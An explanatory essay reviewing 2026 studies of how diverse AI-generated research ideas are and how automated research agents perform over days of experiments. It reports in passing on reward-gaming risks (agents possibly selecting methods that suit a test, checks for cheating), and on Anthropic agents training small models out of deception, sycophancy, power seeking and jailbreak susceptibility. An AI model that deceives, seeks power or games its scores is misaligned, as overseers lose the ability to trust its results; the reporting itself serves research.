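In 2026, Yixuan Tang and Yi Yang compared AI ideas with human papers in 155 research areas across 12 fields, from medicine to sociology. In each run, an agent was given the titles and abstracts of five papers from one area and had to propose a new idea. Four open models generated most of the ideas, and GPT-5.4 generated a smaller sample. Each model worked in five frameworks, the simplest of which was a single prompt. The others included the idea-generating stage of The AI Scientist, and Co-Scientist, in which several agents propose, criticise, rank and revise hypotheses.

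Excluding the failed runs, this produced 219,655 ideas. Tang and Yang had one model summarise every idea and every human paper in the same format, then embedded only the research questions and methods. This should remove much of the difference in wording that worried Deng and colleagues.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth within a research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
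| Share of next year's common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The second row shows the distance from the average of the five starting papers. The human papers in that row are later papers that cited at least one of the five. The keywords in the third row are the most frequent 10% in the field's papers from the following year.

One set of five starting papers dealt with learning from graphs, which are networks of linked points. One paper used random walks through the network and another used polynomials. From this set, the model Gemma 4 proposed one idea in each of five frameworks: PolyWalker, PolyWalk-LR, PolyDiff-GNN, AdaptiveWalk-GNN and GraphMamba. Four of these ideas used polynomials. Across the whole study, 90.4% of ideas included a new method, but only 10.5% had a research question that was absent from the starting papers.

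Mathematics was an exception because the AI ideas there were about as broad as human papers, though they were closer to the starting papers and covered fewer of the next year's keywords. In computer science, the breadth gap was 0.032, smaller than the overall gap of 0.045.

More elaborate frameworks helped only a little. Agents that could search the literature produced ideas farther from the starting papers than the single prompt did, but the other results hardly changed. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, did not produce more widely spread ideas either. In a second test, Tang and Yang measured the average distance of ideas from the centre of their group. It was 0.303 for GPT-5.4, between 0.319 and 0.340 for the four open models, and 0.362 for human papers. GPT-5.4 used only starting papers from 2022, so its sample differs somewhat from the others.

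### A preference for joining things together

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) sorted ideas into types to see what the models do differently, which an average distance doesn't show. They took 11,683 papers from three machine learning conferences and *Nature Communications*, and for each one identified four to eight earlier works it probably grew out of. They then gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier works and asked each model to propose an idea of its own.

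GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine models, also sorted every human and AI idea into one of seven categories for the gap it addressed and one of seven for the method it used. Its labels closely matched those of two of the researchers on a test set of 150 papers.

The models proposed one type of idea, combining existing work, far more often than people did. Between 47.1% and 64.2% of their ideas started from the claim that separate literatures or methods needed connecting, compared with 12.1% of human ideas. Their methods relied mainly on synthesis in 22.5% to 38.7% of cases, compared with 5.1% for people. When Chen and colleagues reduced each idea to its main verb, "integrate" was the verb for 34.2% of the ideas of two models and 2.35% of human ideas. "Replace" was about ten times as common among human ideas.

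Chen and colleagues summarise the concentration with normalised entropy:

H = −(1/log₂ 7) · Σ p(c) · log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of ideas with label c. H is 1 if all seven labels are equally common and 0 if every idea has the same label. For the kind of gap, human ideas scored 0.926 and the models' ideas scored between 0.550 and 0.758. Raising 7 to the power H gives the equivalent number of equally common labels, which is about 6 for people and about 3 to 4.5 for the models.

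The task may have encouraged models to connect papers, since it gave them several and asked for gaps across the set. But the preference persisted when the prompt changed, and it became stronger when models read the full papers instead of abstracts.

The models mostly connected popular concepts that were already close together, which makes those connections less useful to a search that works by recombination. They seldom proposed replacing a weak component or separating two mechanisms that everyone treats as one, though either can give later researchers a new part to combine.

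### Do reasoning models range more widely?

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 models on the hypotheses they proposed in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. Nineteen were ordinary chat models, five were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and two were research agents that could search the web. Each model received the background and the puzzle from a recent paper but not the paper's hypotheses.

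The older chat models produced very similar hypotheses. The reasoning models covered a wider range and differed more from one another, but Bao and colleagues could not draw a firm conclusion about whether they were as varied as people.

They also had 6,749 of the papers' authors rate the hypotheses. The finding about breadth comes from embeddings, not these ratings. The scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, although they considered those ideas less novel. A scientist's approval is therefore a poor test of whether an unfamiliar idea is worth pursuing.

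Even the reasoning models rarely hypothesized that two things were unrelated or that a treatment had no effect. People did so more often than any of the models. An equivalent hypothesis in machine learning would be that a component everyone uses makes no difference.

Chen and colleagues found a less encouraging effect of reasoning. Switching on thinking mode raised the share of ideas about connecting separate work from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both findings could be right, because a model can apply the same kind of idea to a wider range of subjects. Chen and colleagues' comparison was better controlled, since only the thinking mode changed, but they tested just two models.

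### Did the starting papers cause the narrowness?

Tang and Yang's agents each started from five papers, although most could search for more, while a human researcher may have read hundreds. A human paper also qualified by citing just one of those papers, so we would expect it to lie farther from the average of the five, however imaginative its authors were. These differences make the second row of the table hard to interpret.

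The starting papers don't easily explain the breadth gap. Tang and Yang used 20 different sets of papers for each area and year, so no more than about 5% of the pairs they compared came from the same set. Even if the two ideas in each of those pairs had been identical, the remaining pairs would have averaged about 0.58, still below the human figure of 0.599.

Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, tested how reading papers affects language models' ideas, using 45,000 machine learning ideas. They gave models either eight papers at a time, chosen by one of five methods, or no papers. Ideas from the same eight papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less varied than ideas written without papers. Ideas pooled across different sets of papers were 10.2% to 18.1% more varied under four of the five methods.

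In 79.3% of the ideas Wang and colleagues analysed, one or two of the eight papers had the most influence on every part of the idea. The order of the papers also mattered. Even after shuffling, the first paper in the list received between 21.7% and 34.5% of the measured influence, compared with 12.5% if all eight had counted equally. Varying what each agent reads is therefore an easy way to reduce some of the sameness. Wang and colleagues didn't compare the results with human ideas, so it isn't clear how much of the gap between models and people this would close.

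Letting an agent choose its own reading may not make its ideas more original. *AgentIdeaBench* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared models given a fixed reading list with the same models using a search tool. Searching made the hypotheses clearer, more specific and more feasible, particularly for strong models, but their originality scores didn't change significantly.

### One model against thousands of authors

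Human papers come from thousands of people who have read and done different things, which Deng and colleagues argue is a major source of human variety. One person usually gets stuck on a theme, but a birdwatcher and a software engineer get stuck on different ones. A language model learns from all of these people and blends their knowledge, so a hundred separate sessions tend to start with the same ideas.

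Using several models doesn't seem to widen the range of ideas much. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that different models given the same paper wrote hypotheses with an average similarity of 0.64 in one collection of papers and 0.70 in another. Hypotheses about different papers averaged 0.39 and 0.30. The paper also estimates the effective number of distinct ideas in a set. By this measure, two identical ideas count as one, two unrelated ideas as two, and two with a similarity of 0.7 as about 1.5. Taking ten hypotheses from ten models instead of one raised this number for every paper, but only slightly.

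Giving the model different starting points worked better. Deng and colleagues asked it to answer as various ordinary people, and had it draft short titles and revise them to be more different from one another before writing out the ideas. With both instructions, its ideas for fitness products were more varied than those of human participants. They judged variety by what the ideas meant, which avoids the problem with wording. Coming up with fitness products takes much less expertise than research, so the method might not work as well for research ideas.

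Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, provide similar evidence from computer science. Their agents searched papers published up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the team compared with papers from 2026. A language model judged whether documents shared a problem, motivation, approach or research plan. The diversity score is roughly the share of an idea's content that its closest neighbours lack. The table shows results on machine learning systems for two of the six models.

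| Source | No assigned topic | Assigned topics |
|---|---|---|
| K2 Horizon | 48.6% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31.9% | 74.3% |
| Human papers | 85.0% | – |

Most of the difference from human papers disappeared once each agent had its own topic. Letting later agents also read earlier proposals raised K2 Horizon's score only to 84.6%, so the lack of shared memory was not its main problem. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because the human set had 5,188 papers and each AI set had 300. A paper in a larger set is more likely to have a close neighbour, which lowers its score.

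Human papers are also filtered before publication, an advantage that is harder to remove. Researchers drop ideas that someone else has already published, and reviewers reject others, while Tang and Yang kept every AI idea that came out in a usable format. Outside science, *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing unpublished ideas from people and language models, such as new businesses or unusual uses for an object. The ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 were less varied than those from people in all five datasets, so filtering is unlikely to explain the whole gap, at least for those older models.

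### Are the unusual ideas any good?

A set of bad ideas can be very broad, so distance between embeddings doesn't measure scientific value. Tang and Yang tried to estimate value by scoring each AI idea by the citations of the 20 human papers closest to it. The average score was 21% below that of later human papers, though GPT-5.4's ideas scored about as well as human papers. But when Tang and Yang tested the method on human papers, the correlation between a paper's citations and those of its neighbours was only 0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the variation.

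Zhong and colleagues asked whether AI proposals that matched no 2026 paper were overlooked opportunities. Eleven reviewers scored 192 documents without knowing which were AI proposals. The unmatched proposals averaged 46.6 out of 100 for expected success, compared with 72.4 for human papers that matched no proposal. The gap was smaller for proposals that matched a paper (54.2 against 69.0).

This is the best evidence so far that the models' unusual ideas are mostly weaker. But the reviewers judged the proposals before anyone had run the experiments, and they correctly guessed that most of the AI proposals came from an AI. They might also doubt a stepping stone because it looks odd.

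Zhong and colleagues found that the models produced plenty of combinations of task and method. They labelled each document in research on automated research with a task and a method. When agents had assigned topics and could read earlier proposals, one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, produced 3,441 different pairs, compared with 2,871 in the same number of human papers. The model's pairs covered only about half of the human work, when each pair is weighted by how often people used it. The model combined much the same tasks and methods as people did, but in different ways, and the reviews suggest that people chose better combinations.

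### Small models and a small gap

Most of these studies used small or inexpensive models, so the results may not apply to the strongest systems. Chen and colleagues included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were closer to the human pattern than the other models but still far from it. In Tang and Yang's tests, GPT-5.4 had the narrowest range. Wang and colleagues found that, when given no papers to read, models from 2026 were slightly more varied than their 2025 predecessors. These results give little reason to think that capability alone removes the problem, but they don't rule out a change in later models.

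The size of the gap is also hard to judge. Tang and Yang's figures for breadth differ by only 7.5%. For embeddings of length 1, cosine distance is half the square of ordinary distance, so the gap is equivalent to shrinking a cloud of ideas by about 4% in every direction. The cloud would lose 7.5% of its area if ideas varied in only two independent directions, but about 86% of its volume if they varied in 50. We can't tell from the average distance which case is closer to the truth.

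### From narrow proposals to an exhausted field

Si and colleagues' system produced only 200 distinct ideas in 4,000 attempts. If it had been drawing at random from a fixed stock of equally likely ideas, this would mean that it had found almost all of them, but the stock depends on both the system and its instructions. Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024), in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, used the rate of repeats to estimate how many unique ideas a model could produce, and warned that the estimate applied only to one way of prompting it. The same model with the same literature produced a much more varied set when it was assigned topics, which supports their warning.

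These studies are therefore good evidence that language models propose a narrow range of ideas when many copies receive the same instructions, but they provide almost no evidence about whether machine learning has few ideas left. In the urn model, the number of ideas left depends on how many new possibilities each discovery opens, and an untested proposal opens very few. An unexpected result could lead even a repetitive system to an idea it would not have proposed at the start, but the systems in these comparisons stopped before running any experiments.

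## What happens when automated researchers run experiments for days?

In 2026, several groups gave AI agents a research task and left them to run experiments for days with little human help. The agents made steady progress when a program could score their results, but did much worse when success depended on a researcher's judgement.

### Three records from Recursive

The company Recursive released early results from its automated research system in June. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the system, which borrows from open-ended algorithms. It follows many lines of research at once, combines promising branches, and checks whether apparent gains came from luck or cheating.

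One of its tasks, NanoChat autoresearch, allows five minutes on one graphics chip to train a small language model. The score is the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it has not seen before, so lower is better. Several dozen people and hundreds of their agents had already worked on this task together. Recursive removed some minor cheats from the group's best solution before comparing it with its own.

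| Task | Measure | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat autoresearch | Bits per byte | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Seconds to train a small model to a set standard | 79.7 | 77.5 |
| SOL-ExecBench | Average score for 235 GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips | 0.699 | 0.754 |

The first two improvements are each about 2.8%. The third closes 18% of the distance to a score of 1.0, the estimated limit of the hardware.

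The best NanoChat solutions combined changes to the architecture, the attention mechanism, the optimiser (the rule that adjusts a network's weights during training), the training schedules and even the compiler settings. One of the largest gains came from a richer form of short-range memory than the one in the starting program. The solutions mostly recombined and extended existing ideas, but they still beat the work of a large group with the same goal.

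Recursive also started the system from a plain Transformer with a standard optimiser. The score improved from 1.059 to 0.9344. This beat the group's best solution but was worse than the 0.9109 the system reached when it started from a more refined program. If the two searches had similar budgets, the refined program's design decisions were useful stepping stones that the system did not fully replace. Recursive cautions that the language models in its system may have already learned many public techniques in training, so the system may not have rediscovered them independently when it improved the plain Transformer.

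Recursive chose these tasks partly because they are small, quick and reliably scored. In a talk also titled *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, Recursive's Richard Socher (2026) distinguishes short optimisation runs like these from research systems that really improve themselves.

### 153 attempts at one record

People have long competed on the NanoGPT speedrun, and METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, notes that this history lets researchers compare agents with human progress. The company Prime Intellect used a version in which entrants mainly change the optimiser and its settings. The score is the number of training steps a 124-million-parameter network needs to reach a set loss.

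In May, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) described two agents that carried out about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. The better one got the number of steps down to 2,930, compared with a human record of 2,990. By August, the human record was down to 2,600, though that entry was still awaiting approval.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published that month, covers 153 runs with 18 models. In earlier experiments the agents had struggled to come up with new ideas, possibly because they paid too much attention to existing entries, so this time they had no internet access. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps. A new record counted only if the average of eight training runs beat the target loss by a margin that would occur by chance about once in a thousand attempts.

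The best agent, running Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps and so covered 82% of the distance to the human record. Yet none of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Almost every model found the same successful ideas:

- rescaling the updates more effectively before applying them
- limiting the size of weights and updates
- keeping the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) high for longer
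- averaging the weights near the end of training.

All of these resemble methods in the research literature. Prime Intellect could not tell whether the lack of novelty came from the task or from a limit in the models. Removing internet access made the models only slightly more creative, which isn't surprising, because they had already been trained on much of that literature.

The records show whether the gains flattened. The table gives the best run for each of five leading models, and the last two columns are calculated from the others.

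| Model | Steps needed after one day | Final record | Days of agent time | Steps saved on day one | Steps saved per day afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 280 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 245 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 165 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 110 | 81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 130 | 23 |

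Progress slowed in all five runs but did not stop. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day, so small differences between models mean little.

The human record was another 126 steps below Fable 5's, so the slowdown doesn't show that the agents had run out of possible improvements. More likely, later improvements were smaller and therefore harder to detect. Training the same recipe twice gives slightly different losses. Halving the size of a gain roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to tell it from noise, so discoveries can slow down even if many remain.

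### What the best agents did with failures

Since the models had similar ideas, Prime Intellect looked for differences in how they ran experiments. Weaker models often abandoned a whole family of methods after one poor run, or took a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful form of normalisation because of its own scaling errors. As in the example of the untuned Transformer, the mistake is to reject an idea because of a low score that reflects unfinished work.

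Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and retested failed ideas whenever the recipe changed. One late retest saved 31 steps. Opus 5 set a record by retuning a setting it had already dismissed. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms behind its previous record after a new normalisation made them useless. When Fable 5 could find no more single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together.

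A hill-climber that tests one change at a time would reject both changes in such a pair. This is a small case of deception in real machine learning work, and Fable 5 overcame it while still trying to raise a score. It needed some judgement about which pairs to try, because even 50 rejected changes make 1,225 pairs.

### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 Anthropic study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the broader task of reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, revealing private information and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). In an earlier Anthropic study, similar agents had closed 97% of a performance gap on another scored task.

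Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of the literature, proposed training methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes per method and shared their results. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. If a method closed 90%, 90% and 5% of the gaps on three benchmarks, the ordinary mean would be 62%, but the geometric mean would be 34%. An agent therefore gained little by improving one kind of behaviour and neglecting another. The team also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

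For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's behaviour on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

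The agents had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so some of its lead may be luck. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas closed 20%, but the human figure is an average over six researchers. The agents' method was 20% better than the best human proposal.

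The agents used very similar methods. For sycophancy, 98% of proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique from an earlier paper. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. But the agents switched methods when another approach scored better, as they did on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful).

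Scores rose despite this sameness. Chen and colleagues measured how widely the proposals were spread across known families of methods, and this spread meanwhile stayed flat or declined slightly. Starting the agents from human ideas made no clear difference, even when five agents each received a different idea.

In another test, a language model rejected proposals that it didn't consider novel enough. On a 100-point scale, the winning method's novelty rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The new methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve. In a separate audit using simulated conversations, the new method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. So the agents could find good methods outside their usual range, but usually had no reason to look for them.

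When a failure is well studied and the search lasts two days, refining a published technique may be the best strategy, but it leaves the agents dependent on the people who published the technique and built the benchmarks.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

Many research tasks have no clear score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues call such hard-to-supervise tasks "fuzzy". They warn that automating them could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments.

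In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on open questions with a method they call shadow evaluation. An agent receives the main question of a paper that is not yet public, so it can't look up the findings. The paper's authors, who have spent months on the question, then review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission.

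The team took one research question from each of two papers. The first was whether training could split a language model's personality into traits that researchers can control separately. The second was how to build a detector that warns when new data are making a certain kind of prediction model less accurate. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own model use and a separate budget for experiments.

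The agents handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring the personality paper 2 and the detector paper 1 on a six-point scale. Both reviewers thought the early hypotheses resembled their own first approaches, so those early hypotheses were not the problem.

The agents went wrong in how they tested their hypotheses. They began with the most ambitious one, tried it on small or artificial datasets, and gave it up when the result was weak. The personality agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration with three methods, but settled on one after five hours. The detector agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the rest of its time writing a paper to argue that the models' internal workings offered no advantage for detecting the problem.

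If a sound idea has a 30% chance of showing a clear effect in a small experiment, a researcher who drops ideas after one failed experiment will discard it 70% of the time. With three independent attempts, the chance of discarding it falls to 34%.

The agents also stuck with their final choice when AI reviewers repeatedly criticised the drafts, often for the same faults that the human experts later found. They added caveats and narrowed their claims instead. David Africa, one of the human reviewers, observed that one agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one." Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 budget unspent.

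GPT-5.6 Sol made many of the same mistakes when it tried the detector question in different software, but it spent its budget differently. It used up the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on small tests of different hypotheses, which left little for a larger experiment.

Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The strongest evidence is therefore the logs, which record when the agents dropped each approach and how much of the budget remained. The team could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research, so the results may understate what the best models could do at the time.

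### Station makes agents persist

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) describes Station, a simulated research community designed to correct this habit of giving up early. Six agents, based on models from three companies, choose their own directions, run experiments and publish papers that the others can read. A run lasts 300 ticks, and each agent takes one turn per tick.

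Du and Chung added a supervisor agent that does no research itself. It keeps each of the other agents on the direction that agent chose for at least 60 ticks and refuses nearly all requests to change sooner. They also required each agent to assess its recent work every 50 ticks from the viewpoint of an outside expert.

To measure progress without a score, Du and Chung gave the systems the questions from three conference papers but withheld the findings. Before any runs began, they divided each paper's main results into 10 to 12 smaller findings. An AI evaluator counted how many of these each system's final report stated and supported with evidence. The evaluator agreed with one of the original researchers on 64 of 66 sampled judgements.

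| Question | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2, with three different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a game-playing network make plans? | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Do a language model's outputs have a simple shared structure? | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How do networks with memory represent time? | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

When Du and Chung removed both the supervisor and the reflections, recovery on the planning question fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, and the average project shortened from 67 ticks to 55.5. The greatest losses were among findings that required an agent to build on an earlier one. For example, an agent had to find where the network represented its plan before it could alter that representation and see whether the network's behaviour changed. Without the supervisor and reflections, agents tended to keep finding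 representations and go no further.

This is fairly direct evidence that giving up early can make a search miss stepping stones, though it comes from only three runs of each version on one question. The reduced version also remained far ahead of the other systems. Station led the best of them by 56.6 points on that question, and the two mechanisms account for 17.9 of those points, about a third. The rest could come from the mixture of models, the shared papers or other differences between the systems.

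The models may also have seen some of the original papers in training. The planning paper came out in April 2025, after the training cutoff of some models but before that of others. But simply asking the models did not recover most of the findings.

In two further tests without a target paper, Station found results that other researchers were reporting at about the same time. One was a way to reduce a vision model's errors by halving the output of certain components in its last two layers. This raised the number of correct answers on the agents' 40 test questions from 28 to 35, a gain of 17.5 percentage points. The small test had greatly exaggerated the benefit for that model, which gained only 0.8 points when Du and Chung tried it on 1,000 other questions. The method did work on another model, which gained 12.7 points.

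### When should a researcher give up?

The previous section looked at how similar language models' proposals are. The shadow evaluations show that a search can also narrow when automated researchers propose several good directions but drop all except the safest after weak tests, a problem that more varied proposals would not fix.

An agent that persists with one direction has less time for others. Six agents working for 300 ticks could run 90 projects of 20 ticks each, or 30 projects of 60 ticks. The 90 short projects would cover more directions but miss any discovery that takes 50 ticks of continuous work. Station partly avoids this choice by having several agents commit to their own directions at the same time. Each agent explores narrowly for a while, but the group may still cover a wide area.

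But a rule against changing direction could also have kept the detector agent on its unpromising paper. That agent gave up good hypotheses too soon and kept a poor one too long. The best agents in Prime Intellect's runs moved on from failed ideas but recorded them and tried them again under new conditions, much as an open-ended search returns to its archive. This is easier on a scored task, because a retest quickly shows whether the old idea has become useful.

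Station's agents persisted, but they didn't always choose good ideas to pursue. One author of the planning paper rated 24 of their proposals that went beyond the paper's findings, and gave three quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5. This fits the weak judgement of research proposals that Baig and colleagues found with *TASTE*. Du and Chung also describe a streetlight effect, in which agents prefer questions that are easy to investigate. On the question about memory, the original paper explained how the network forgets. The agents had no official score to optimise, so they often tried to improve the network's performance instead, which they could measure.

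### Checkable and open-ended research

In a November 2026 essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan write of a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. All three also worked on the shadow evaluations, where they give their reasons in more detail. An agent can improve its score on a fixed measure by trial and error, but the score doesn't show which hypotheses to consider, what evidence would settle a question, or when to start again.

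Kirgis and colleagues concede that this gap might not prevent AI from speeding up AI research. Nobody knows how much progress at the leading companies comes from open-ended work and how much from improving results on well-defined measures. If most comes from improving those results, systems like Recursive's could matter a great deal without writing an original paper.

The mathematical results of October 2026 also complicate the division, because a finished proof can be checked even though a half-finished one has no score. Agents seem to need a reliable way to recognise success, even if they can't measure progress along the way. The shadow evaluations don't show whether an AI reviewer could provide this check. The agents' built-in reviewer never accepted a draft, but it was given only bad papers and might have rejected good ones too. An outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts.

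### From days to years

Even the scored results are hard to extrapolate over years. Fable 5 had saved 280 steps after one day and 564 after 8.7 days. A logarithmic curve and a power curve can both pass exactly through these two points. Extended to a year, the logarithmic curve gives 1,055 steps saved and a training run of about 2,235 steps, while the power curve gives 1,891 steps saved and a run of about 1,400. Neither is a serious forecast, but the gap between them shows how little we can learn from eight days about which kind of growth the search is following.

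Longer runs do not necessarily find more. Station had recovered 61.2% of the findings by tick 100, and the next 200 ticks raised this only to 62.7%. The agents may have run out of useful things to do, but we can't tell from this measure because it counts only the findings on a fixed list. If an agent had discovered something the original researchers missed, its score would not have gone up.

A short run also ends before anyone can learn whether a result is a stepping stone, which took years for diffusion models. Each of Prime Intellect's runs started from the same 3,290-step recipe, so agents couldn't build on what other runs had found. Over several years, results would accumulate and the models would improve. Opus 5's recipe needed 98 fewer steps than Opus 4.8's after about the same amount of time.

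Prime Intellect cites a related test by the company Intology, in which agents recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress on the speedrun. The agents had about 2.7 days, less than 2% of five months, so the result doesn't show that they were slower than people. It also doesn't show whether they could have kept up their pace for the full five months.

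## What makes a group of automated researchers spread out or converge?

Prime Intellect's agents each worked alone. Agents in a group can build on one another's discoveries and divide a problem between them. But copies of one model share the same tendencies, and once they can read each other's results, they may all move to whichever idea has the best results so far.

### Nine copies of Claude

The most direct comparison comes from the earlier Anthropic study in which agents closed 97% of a performance gap. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, which is how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. It stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the student had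 to learn which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, a method that gets the student to 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, posting their findings on a forum and keeping their code in shared storage. Their best method scored 0.97. The work took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

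Anthropic had given each copy a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data or using tools that examine a model's internal workings. A second team of nine started without these directions. Its members quickly settled on similar ideas, and the team scored just under 0.69, almost triple the human score.

To track how far the agents spread out, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods. At each step they calculated the entropy of the families across the agents, this time in bits rather than scaled to a maximum of 1. Nine agents in nine families give 3.17 bits. If six work on self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers, and the other three each choose a different family, the entropy is 1.45 bits, equivalent to about 2.7 equally popular families. The undirected team's entropy soon collapsed as its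 agents converged on a few families such as self-training, while the directed team stayed spread out.

Different starting points are bound to raise entropy at first. The more informative result is that the directed agents stayed apart for so long even though they could read everything the others had found. But there was only one team of each kind, so luck may explain part of the difference in the teams' scores.

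Anthropic's later study of ten alignment failures found no clear benefit from giving five agents different human ideas, possibly because those ideas were specific. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the agents made much slower progress. The pool was heavily skewed towards self-training, and many ideas that sounded sensible didn't work. A vague direction starts an agent in a different part of the search space but leaves it free to change its plan when a test fails.

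The winning method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, but the runner-up worsened performance on code. When the team tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the result improved by half a point, which was within the noise. The agents could check their scores as often as they liked, so they may have selected methods that happened to suit the test. A varied group of agents can still end up with methods that work mainly on the models and data it was given.

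### Variety as insurance

In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) looked for a link between idea diversity and success in 11,000 runs on MLE-bench, a benchmark of 75 past machine learning competitions. An agent wins a medal if its score would have ranked high enough among the human entrants. They measured diversity as the entropy of the types of model the agent planned to build in its initial ideas (at most five).

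Agents with more varied plans won more medals. The stronger language models proposed an average of 3.5 types of model, and the weaker ones 2.8. But a stronger language model probably also writes better code, so this correlation doesn't show that variety caused the success.

Audran-Reiss and colleagues ran an experiment on 22 of the competitions with a single language model. When they changed the prompt to ask for similar ideas, the share of competitions in which the agent tried at most two types of model rose from 40% to 70%. The share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points in one agent framework and 8.4 in another.

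About half of this loss came from two competitions. In both, the agents told to propose similar ideas kept trying to use the T5 model and ran out of time. The ordinary agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other plans to fall back on.

Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of getting any given design to work. If it tries five unrelated designs, the chance that at least one works is 92%. If it tries five versions of one design that all work or fail together, the chance stays at 40%. This benefit of variety should shrink as agents become better programmers. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect that variety will then matter more for exploring the space of solutions, but their experiment couldn't separate the two benefits.

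### How discussion narrows ideas

Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied over 10,000 research proposals that groups of agents wrote after discussing a topic. Each type of group held 50 separate discussions on each of 20 topics. They measured diversity with the Vendi score, which is roughly the effective number of distinct ideas in a set, so a low score means that groups with no contact wrote similar proposals.

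Groups of agents playing early-career researchers, with nobody in charge, scored 8.08 for the variety of their proposals. Groups playing experts from different fields scored 4.65, and groups with a senior leader were also very narrow. An AI judge rated the experts' proposals somewhat higher, at 8.50 out of 10 compared with 7.88 for the early-career groups. Combining expertise with hierarchy or fixed roles narrowed the ideas. Expertise alone did not, since agents playing senior researchers produced more varied proposals than juniors when they talked as equals.

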